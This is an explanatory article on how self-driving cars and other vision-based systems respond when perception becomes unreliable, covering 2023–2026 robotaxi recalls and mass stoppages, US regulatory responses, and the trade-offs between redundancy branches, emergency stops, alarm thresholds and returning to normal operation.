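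Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The updated version would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven about 171 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025. At Cruise's estimated rate, about 2 to 17 such collisions could occur over that distance. Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail.

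Sudden braking can also injure the people inside a car. The news site TechCrunch obtained injury reports from the US workplace safety agency, OSHA. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event.

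These stops had more than one cause. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* says that cars often braked for "phantom debris", a false detection that an unfamiliar input might have triggered. But contractors for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described software shutting down and stopping the car abruptly, which can happen without a perception error. Engadget mentions no recall or other remedy for these injuries, and notes that the data are incomplete because OSHA's reporting rules are narrow. The data also can't be used to calculate an injury rate without the number of miles driven.

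Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes robotaxis that braked unexpectedly with another vehicle close behind. Either that vehicle made the sensors less precise, or the software reacted wrongly to a perceived risk ahead.

### Stops that came late or not at all

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down but kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt.

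A better out-of-domain monitor would probably not have prevented this, because the car had already detected the danger but only slowed down. Slowing down allows more time to trigger a stop, but without a stop the car still reaches the water.

Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, it applied an interim remedy that narrowed the operational design domain. Weather-related controls and map changes now keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding is high. These restrictions are only as reliable as the weather information. When Waymo filed its report in May, it was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA, the US road safety agency, asked Waymo to describe it.

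Waymo's other large recall of 2026 concerned freeway construction zones. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. The report describes a higher risk of collisions but mentions none that occurred.

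It gives two causes, one or both of which may have applied. The software may not have recognised the construction zone, possibly because the signs or cones looked unlike those in the training data. Or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In that case, the car could have recognised the cones and still driven between them, so a second perception branch would not have helped.

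Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May events, began updating 3,871 vehicles on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them a higher priority. It also now slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Remote staff can now do more to help a car that has entered a zone.

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle in Las Vegas came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where emergency crews had not yet placed cones. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote employee, and the crews closed two of the three lanes. Nobody was injured.

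This event is the closest of these to the fog case. Zoox's software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which impairs the same sensors as fog. A monitor that flagged the first smoky images could have slowed the vehicle before it entered, but Zoox does not say whether its training data included smoke, which sensors failed to detect the scene, or whether any monitor raised a flag. It tightened its measures for avoiding active fires and released new software to all 105 vehicles on 15 July. It found no other such event in its records.

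A car can also stop correctly and then leave too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars out of the way of priority vehicles. If those features caused the early departures, as the report seems to imply, a rule against blocking traffic overrode the requirement to remain stopped. Waymo updated the software on all affected vehicles. There is no sign that an out-of-domain input was involved.

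### When many cars stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in front of junctions with their hazard lights on, and others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that a choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

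The cars could clearly handle dark traffic signals. A network may have been uncertain about some of the junctions, but Waymo doesn't say what prompted the individual requests to remote staff. The congestion came from many requests arriving at once. Suppose 20 remote employees each need one minute per request. They can answer almost all of 500 requests immediately if these are spread over five hours. If all 500 arrive within ten minutes, the staff answer 200 in that time, and the last of the other 300 cars waits another 15 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

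In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith considered other explanations too. The power cut might have disrupted the wireless links, or the cars might have rejected the remote staff's recommendations. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If staff handle requests first come, first served, they may clear a car that can't move until the car in front is cleared. They would have to treat the blocked cars as one system and release them in the right order.

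Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for help should count as Level 4. He argues that if a human driver would not stop there, Level 3 may be the better classification, because the car depends on a person to resolve the situation.

Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce the load on remote staff, but if it does so because the cars send fewer confirmation requests, people will also check fewer of the difficult crossings. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and more training for emergency crews.

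Even more cars may have stopped at once in Wuhan, China, where at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, came to a halt on the evening of 31 March 2026. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to GDN Online. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic. One video appeared to show a collision caused by the stoppage.

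No report suggests that the cars misread the road. EVMagz reported that Apollo Go's customer service mentioned network problems, but Baidu had not yet given an official explanation. *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension* (Miller, 2026) attributes the event to a cloud failure and says that China stopped issuing new permits on 29 April. The article appeared on an investor website, and neither claim has firm support elsewhere. If a lost connection did stop the cars, the fallback shut them down but left them in unsafe places.

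Analyzing one vehicle at a time misses this danger. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stops in its lane once every 1,000 hours. If the stops are independent, about one car an hour stops somewhere in the city, and a recovery crew can deal with it. If every stop is caused by an event that affects the whole fleet, the average is the same, but all 1,000 cars stop together once every 1,000 hours. Correlated failures therefore matter across vehicles as well as across the perception branches of one vehicle. Cars running the same software in the same weather are likely to raise the same flags.

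A redundancy branch can help here if it keeps the cars moving without human confirmation. A remote operator is a much weaker backup, because the whole fleet shares the same operators and perhaps the same mobile network. In a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, said the US government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wanted proof that companies could handle an earthquake. Both called for additional permits once a fleet exceeds a certain size. An investigation by US Senator Markey (2026) found that companies differ in where their remote operators work, what qualifications the operators have and how much connection delay is accepted.

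Cars that share software can repeat an error quickly, as the seven Bay Area cars did on one day. But a fleet can also share warnings, so if the first car to enter a closed lane had reported it, Waymo could have routed the others around the lane, provided that somebody recognised the error in time.

### The US regulator's response

A stopped robotaxi can do serious harm by blocking an ambulance. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. It had documented vehicles that blocked ambulances and firefighters, drove into active emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency asked developers to focus on the problem immediately and planned to meet them before the end of the month.

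The letter calls this inability a "functional insufficiency", a term also used in the standard ISO 21448, and rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". If these scenes are a normal part of city driving, manufacturers should include them in their training data and tests. A fallback that stops the car whenever a fire engine looks unfamiliar might leave the car blocking the fire engine's path.

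NHTSA had already begun work on performance requirements in March. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), it expects the work to produce at least one federal safety standard, which must be practicable and use objective tests. Meeting those requirements may be difficult for emergency scenes. A test with a fixed arrangement of smoke, cones and vehicles would be repeatable, but developers could train their networks on that arrangement, and passing would then reveal little about performance in other scenes.

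On 30 July the agency announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standard, as Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* describes. It also opened a public docket for new guidance on emergency crews, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Proposed legislation would require emergency hotlines and geofencing, which lets authorities close an area to robotaxis electronically.

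Two weeks after Zoox filed the smoke recall for 105 robotaxis, the same package allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years. NHTSA can change the operating conditions as it learns more, but with a fleet of that size, many more robotaxis could stop at once.

NHTSA hopes to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives*, last updated on 19 November 2026, lists a workshop on 1 and 2 December that will cover the status of the guidance. For now, the agency relies mainly on investigations and recalls, which usually follow an incident.

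### What crash statistics leave out

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024. It reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

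Waymo's own figures, which run to the end of 2025, show 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of about 38. The IIHS study has no similar comparison for Zoox or Cruise because only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

These figures measure crashes, so they do not conflict with the incidents. US companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but a car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes does not count as one. If an ambulance behind it reaches a patient too late, crash databases do not record the harm. The Zoox vehicle in the smoke hit nothing, according to the published account, and NHTSA learned of the event because Zoox had to report it under a separate exemption programme. Hard braking that gives a test driver whiplash does not count as a crash either.

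The IIHS researchers also excluded minor crashes to compare self-driving cars fairly with human drivers. They judged only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads severe enough for a police report. This is reasonable for that comparison, but it removes low-speed contacts that might reveal a badly chosen stop.

A needless stop enters the crash statistics if another vehicle hits the stopped car, but not if the road is empty. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined serious crashes and found that Waymo's mistakes almost always came from excessive caution. In one case, a Waymo had stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

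To measure obstruction, regulators would need to know how often robotaxis stop in a traffic lane per million miles, how long they stay there, and how often they delay emergency vehicles. Counting mass stoppages separately would also help, because 100 cars that stop together cause a different problem from 100 that stop on different days. Streetsblog USA argues that the new federal standards should test how well a vehicle normally drives, what it does when its confidence drops, and who can then override it.

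## When should the system continue on another branch, and when should it stop?

Suppose a car enters fog on a motorway at 100 km/h and the monitor flags the car's camera network as unreliable. The arbiter can switch to the radar branch and keep driving, or it can start the emergency mode. The table compares the two measures.

| | Redundancy branch | Emergency mode |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | The input lies within the branch's domain, and the branch seldom fails together with the camera network | The car is safe once it has stopped, and it can steer and brake until then |
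| What it costs | Another sensor or network, computing time, an arbiter and separate tests | Little extra hardware, but interrupted trips and crews to recover the cars |
| How it fails | The branch is wrong in the same conditions, or cannot handle the next junction | The car hits something while braking, or another vehicle hits it afterwards |
| How developers can test it | They label flagged frames and count the branch's errors on them | They trigger stops in simulation and on test tracks, at many speeds and places |
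| What it does to availability | The trip continues, perhaps more slowly | The trip ends, even if the flag was a false alarm |

An emergency stop is easier to test than a redundancy branch, which has to handle whatever traffic it meets for as long as it drives. A stop takes only seconds, and developers can repeat it as often as they like. But much of the danger of a stop comes from other drivers, and a test track does not show how they react to a stationary car in fog.

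According to Ferreira and colleagues, research systems most often respond to a flag by switching to a simpler controller that does not use the faulty network. This is difficult in complex surroundings, because even a simple controller has to know where the pedestrians are. Systems that depend on cameras therefore tend to brake or hand control to a driver, although neither is always safe. Hodge and colleagues want developers to decide on the response before deployment, including the immediate action, how to assess the effect of the alert, and how to correct its cause.

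### How long to keep driving

A car can also use both measures, because a redundancy branch can take it to a better place to stop. The following example uses invented numbers:

- Stopping in the motorway lane causes a serious accident once in 10,000 stops (R_lane).
- Stopping on the hard shoulder causes one once in 100,000 stops (R_shoulder).
- Driving on the redundancy branch causes one with a probability of one in a million per second (r).

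If the shoulder is t seconds away, driving there is safer than stopping in the lane as long as

r · t + R_shoulder < R_lane

and therefore

t < (R_lane − R_shoulder) / r = (0.0001 − 0.00001) / 0.000001 = 90 seconds

At 100 km/h, the car covers 2.5 kilometres in that time. If the branch is ten times worse, the limit drops to 9 seconds, or 250 metres.

Suppose the shoulder begins 30 seconds ahead. Driving there and stopping carries a total risk of 4 in 100,000, and stopping in the lane carries a risk of 10 in 100,000. Finishing a trip with 20 minutes left would carry a risk of 120 in 100,000, so the branch is good enough to reach the shoulder but not to complete the trip. For finishing the trip to be as safe as driving to the shoulder and stopping there, the branch would have to cause at most one serious accident in about 117 million seconds, or 3.25 million kilometres at 100 km/h.

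The risk r must be the branch's risk just after the camera network has failed, which can be much higher than its average risk if their failures are correlated. This risk will often be uncertain. If there is a 10% chance that the fog has also made the branch ten times as risky, the expected risk is 1.9 in a million per second, and the time limit falls from 90 to 47 seconds.

The risk of stopping also depends on where the car is and whether other cars stop at the same time. On a quiet street, stopping in the lane may be as safe as stopping anywhere else, so the car gains nothing by driving on. If many cars stop at once, as in San Francisco and Wuhan, each may wait in traffic longer for help, so it is more worthwhile for each car to reach a place where it blocks nobody.

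### What false alarms cost

Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres a day and each car stops whenever its monitor raises an alarm. With one false alarm per 10,000 kilometres, the fleet makes 100 needless stops a day. If all of these happen in a motorway lane, they would cause one serious accident every 100 days at the invented risk given above.

The operator can reduce stops by raising the threshold so that the monitor flags only more unusual inputs, but the monitor then also misses more real failures. Suppose the monitor computes one score per kilometre, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 if the perception is usable and on 5 if it is not. Suppose also that perception fails on ten of the million kilometres each day.

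| Threshold | Needless stops per day | Share of failures missed | Missed failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 1,000 | 3% | 0.3 |
| 3.72 | 100 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 4.26 | 10 | 23% | 2.3 |
| 4.75 | 1 | 40% | 4.0 |

Raising the threshold from 3.72 to 4.75 eliminates 99 of the 100 needless stops but quadruples the missed failures. If one missed failure in 100 leads to a serious accident, the fleet has an accident about every 25 days at the higher threshold and about every 50 days at the lower one, even counting the accidents that needless stops cause.

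The operator may still prefer the higher threshold. Needless stops annoy passengers and other drivers every day, and the operator can easily count them. Missed failures leave no flag in the records and usually cause no accident, so the operator may not notice that they have become more common.

Simulation can show how many dangerous situations a monitor prevents and how many of its interventions are unnecessary. Ferreira and colleagues describe work by Stocco and others, who counted both by running the same driving scenarios with and without a monitor. Guérin and others proposed three measures for such comparisons: safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss. A developer could use them to compare a redundancy branch with an emergency stop at the same threshold.

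### Responses between continuing and stopping

False alarms matter less if the response is mild. A car could slow down at a score of 3.09 and stop only at 3.72. In the example, the fleet's cars would then slow down needlessly 1,000 times a day in total but stop needlessly only 100 times.

Slowing down helps because the car needs less distance to stop. If a network can still detect obstacles 50 metres away, and the car takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s², it can stop in time from 65 km/h. If the range shrinks to 15 metres, the limit is 33 km/h. But a slower car takes longer to reach the shoulder. A kilometre takes 36 seconds at 100 km/h and 60 seconds at 60 km/h, so slowing down reduces the total risk only if the risk per second falls by more than 40%. That seems likely on an empty road, since the braking distance falls from 96 to 35 metres, but less likely among lorries travelling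 at 90 km/h.

The car can also widen its safety margins. If it normally leaves 1.5 metres when it passes a cyclist, and its position estimates have become half a metre less accurate, it should leave 2 metres. If the road is too narrow for that, it has to stay behind the cyclist.

Restricting manoeuvres keeps the car out of situations where it would need accurate perception or could not stop safely. For example, a car whose camera network may be unreliable should not start to overtake a lorry. Fallback-Safe MPC builds in a similar restriction by always keeping a safe stop possible. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a drone avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data, so that errors in its learned model of its own motion have less serious consequences. They argue that keeping learned components in conditions like those they were trained on also reduces the need for fallbacks.

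The perception output can also become more cautious. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a system that cannot distinguish between "car" and "truck" could report "vehicle" instead. The planner could still respond to a large object ahead and allow for the length and weight of a truck. This does not help if the network has failed to detect the vehicle.

Some robots can avoid places where their perception is likely to be unreliable. *Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots* proposes that a robot either avoid unfamiliar locations or stop and ask a person for help. Rahman and colleagues describe a system by Gurau and others that uses earlier visits to predict how well a pedestrian detector will work at a particular location. The robot may drive autonomously there only if the predicted performance is good enough. A car could use such predictions to plan its route, but records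 from clear days would not reliably predict performance on the same street in fog.

### Robots that become cautious in unfamiliar places

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes an early robot with a graded response to unfamiliar surroundings. Its deep network guided it through familiar types of surroundings 50% faster than a cautious baseline method could. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, checked whether the current image was unfamiliar. If it was, the robot reverted to the cautious behaviour and kept going.

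False alarms delay such a robot only slightly. In a minute of needless caution, it covers a distance that would otherwise take 40 seconds, so it loses 20 seconds. If a fifth of its route is unfamiliar, its average speed is still 36% above the baseline. Driving slowly through unfamiliar places also lets it collect images for further training, so its domain can grow. A robot that stopped at the first unfamiliar image would learn much less about what lay ahead.

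Richter and Roy go too far when they claim that this makes it possible to use the robot anywhere, regardless of its training. The autoencoder would have to recognise every kind of unfamiliar input that would mislead the network, and later tests of monitors have found many missed errors. The cautious behaviour would also have to be safe in places its designers did not anticipate.

The navigation system *SaferPath* (2026) always limits what its network may decide, so it does not have to wait for a flag. The network suggests a direction, and a separate planner turns it into a path that satisfies safety constraints. The planner handles normal movement through safe areas and emergency avoidance of obstacles. The system performed more than 40% better than leading models that control the robot directly from images, but it could still hit obstacles outside the camera's field of view. Because the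 system depends on camera images, fog would probably impair both the suggested direction and the safety check.

### A guard for a taxiing aircraft

An aircraft that taxis by camera can take another picture instead of aborting immediately. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu et al., 2023) calculates how this affects the probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of aborting. The network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to that line. Failure means moving more than 8 metres from the centre line or turning more than 35 degrees away from it.

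The researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and headings, sorted the headings into three groups and counted the errors. The "straight" group covers headings within about 12 degrees of the centre line.

| True heading | Estimated as straight | Estimated as left | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|
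| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for the position and combined both tables with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The program PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft fails within a given number of steps.

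The guard checks the values inside the network against rules derived from examples where the estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If they match a rule, the system rejects the image and reads the camera again. After M rejections in a row, it aborts and hands over to a fail-safe, such as the pilot.

The guard accepted 9,125 of the images (82.1%). It reduced the probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of turning too far, because the network was more accurate on the accepted images. In the plots by Păsăreanu and colleagues, the confidence intervals for a horizon of four steps lie below roughly 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for turning too far. A risk near the upper end of these intervals would be far too high for an aircraft in service, but the system was at an early stage, and the industrial partner was more interested in the trends than in exact values.

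They describe the probability of aborting as very small. The check rejects 17.9% of images, so the chance that the next M images all fail is 0.179^M. For M = 10, this is about 3 in 100 million, and the system would process about 36 million images on average before aborting. For M = 3, the chance is 0.6%, and the system would abort after about 210 images on average.

This calculation assumes that each image passes or fails independently of the one before. Successive images of the same fog bank are not independent, so a real aircraft would abort more often than the model predicts, though the abort would usually be justified. The model also keeps the aircraft in place while the camera tries again. At 5 m/s and ten images per second, a real aircraft would move 5 metres during ten attempts.

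In moderately bad conditions, the guard could reject half of all images, and the system would then process about 2,000 images on average before ten rejections occurred in a row. Until then, it would steer using the accepted images, even though errors might be more common among them than in the data the developers used to test the guard. An additional limit on the share of rejected images would detect such conditions sooner.

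Taking another picture also fails if the cause stays in view. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), a runway marking misled the same type of network, and the simulated aircraft left the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch, the aircraft completed its task. The network also caused more failures near the edges of the runway, where there is least room for error. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that their network worked best on the centre line, probably because most of its training images came from there. Keeping the aircraft close to the centre line therefore leaves more room for error and keeps the network in-domain.

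*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* uses this kind of analysis to find situations in which the whole system fails, and builds a run-time monitor to detect and mitigate these failures. The monitor should avoid some false alarms, because many wrong estimates are harmless. Păsăreanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of an aircraft more than 2.7 metres off the centre line and turned by more than about 12 degrees. The network can wrongly report either that the aircraft is near the centre line or that it is heading straight, but making both errors together could lead to a failure.

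Păsăreanu derives safety conditions on the network's estimates from a worst-case analysis, which allows the network to be wrong in any way. A monitor that blocks the aircraft whenever the estimates violate these conditions keeps it safe within the model, but can also prevent it from operating. Developers therefore also need an average-case analysis to determine how often the system would stop.

### Returning to normal operation

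A car on its radar branch should eventually return to the camera network, because it needs a camera to read signs and traffic lights. If it switches back as soon as the flag clears, a score close to the threshold can make it change branches many times a minute.

Two separate thresholds prevent most repeated switching between branches. With a reconstruction monitor, for example, the car could stop using the camera network when the score falls below 18 dB and return to it only when the score rises above 19 dB. A score that fluctuates between 18.2 and 18.8 dB would not cause any switch. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid repeatedly switching the heating on and off.

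The score should also stay clear for some time before the car leaves the radar branch. Suppose the fog has a five-second gap every 30 seconds. A car that switches back after three clear seconds would change branches 240 times an hour, while one that waits for ten seconds would stay on the radar branch until the fog ends.

A short wait is also risky because the monitor can miss bad frames. If it checks five frames per second and misses 10% of the bad ones independently, it will wrongly pass three frames in a row about 16 times in an hour of fog. It will wrongly pass six in a row about once in 60 hours of fog. Real misses tend to cluster, so the car should wait longer than these figures suggest.

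If the rule for returning to normal operation is too strict, the system might never return. The taxiing guard rejects 17.9% of images even in its test data. If it had to accept ten in a row before the aircraft could resume normal operation, this would take about 35 images on average, but 50 in a row would take more than 100,000. A better rule would require, for example, that the guard accept at least 35 of the last 50 images. The guard would nearly always meet this requirement in normal conditions, but only about 0.3% of the time if each image had a 50% chance of rejection.

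Waiting also adds risk, and at the invented rate of one in a million per second, ten more seconds on the redundancy branch add as much as a stop on the shoulder. The car can use this time to run the camera network in the background and compare its detections with the radar's. It can then return to the camera network at reduced speed and lift the limit after a further clear period.

The number of flags matters too. Glare may explain a single flag that clears after two seconds. A third flag within ten minutes probably means a longer-lasting change in conditions, and the car should then use the redundancy branch to reach a good place to stop.
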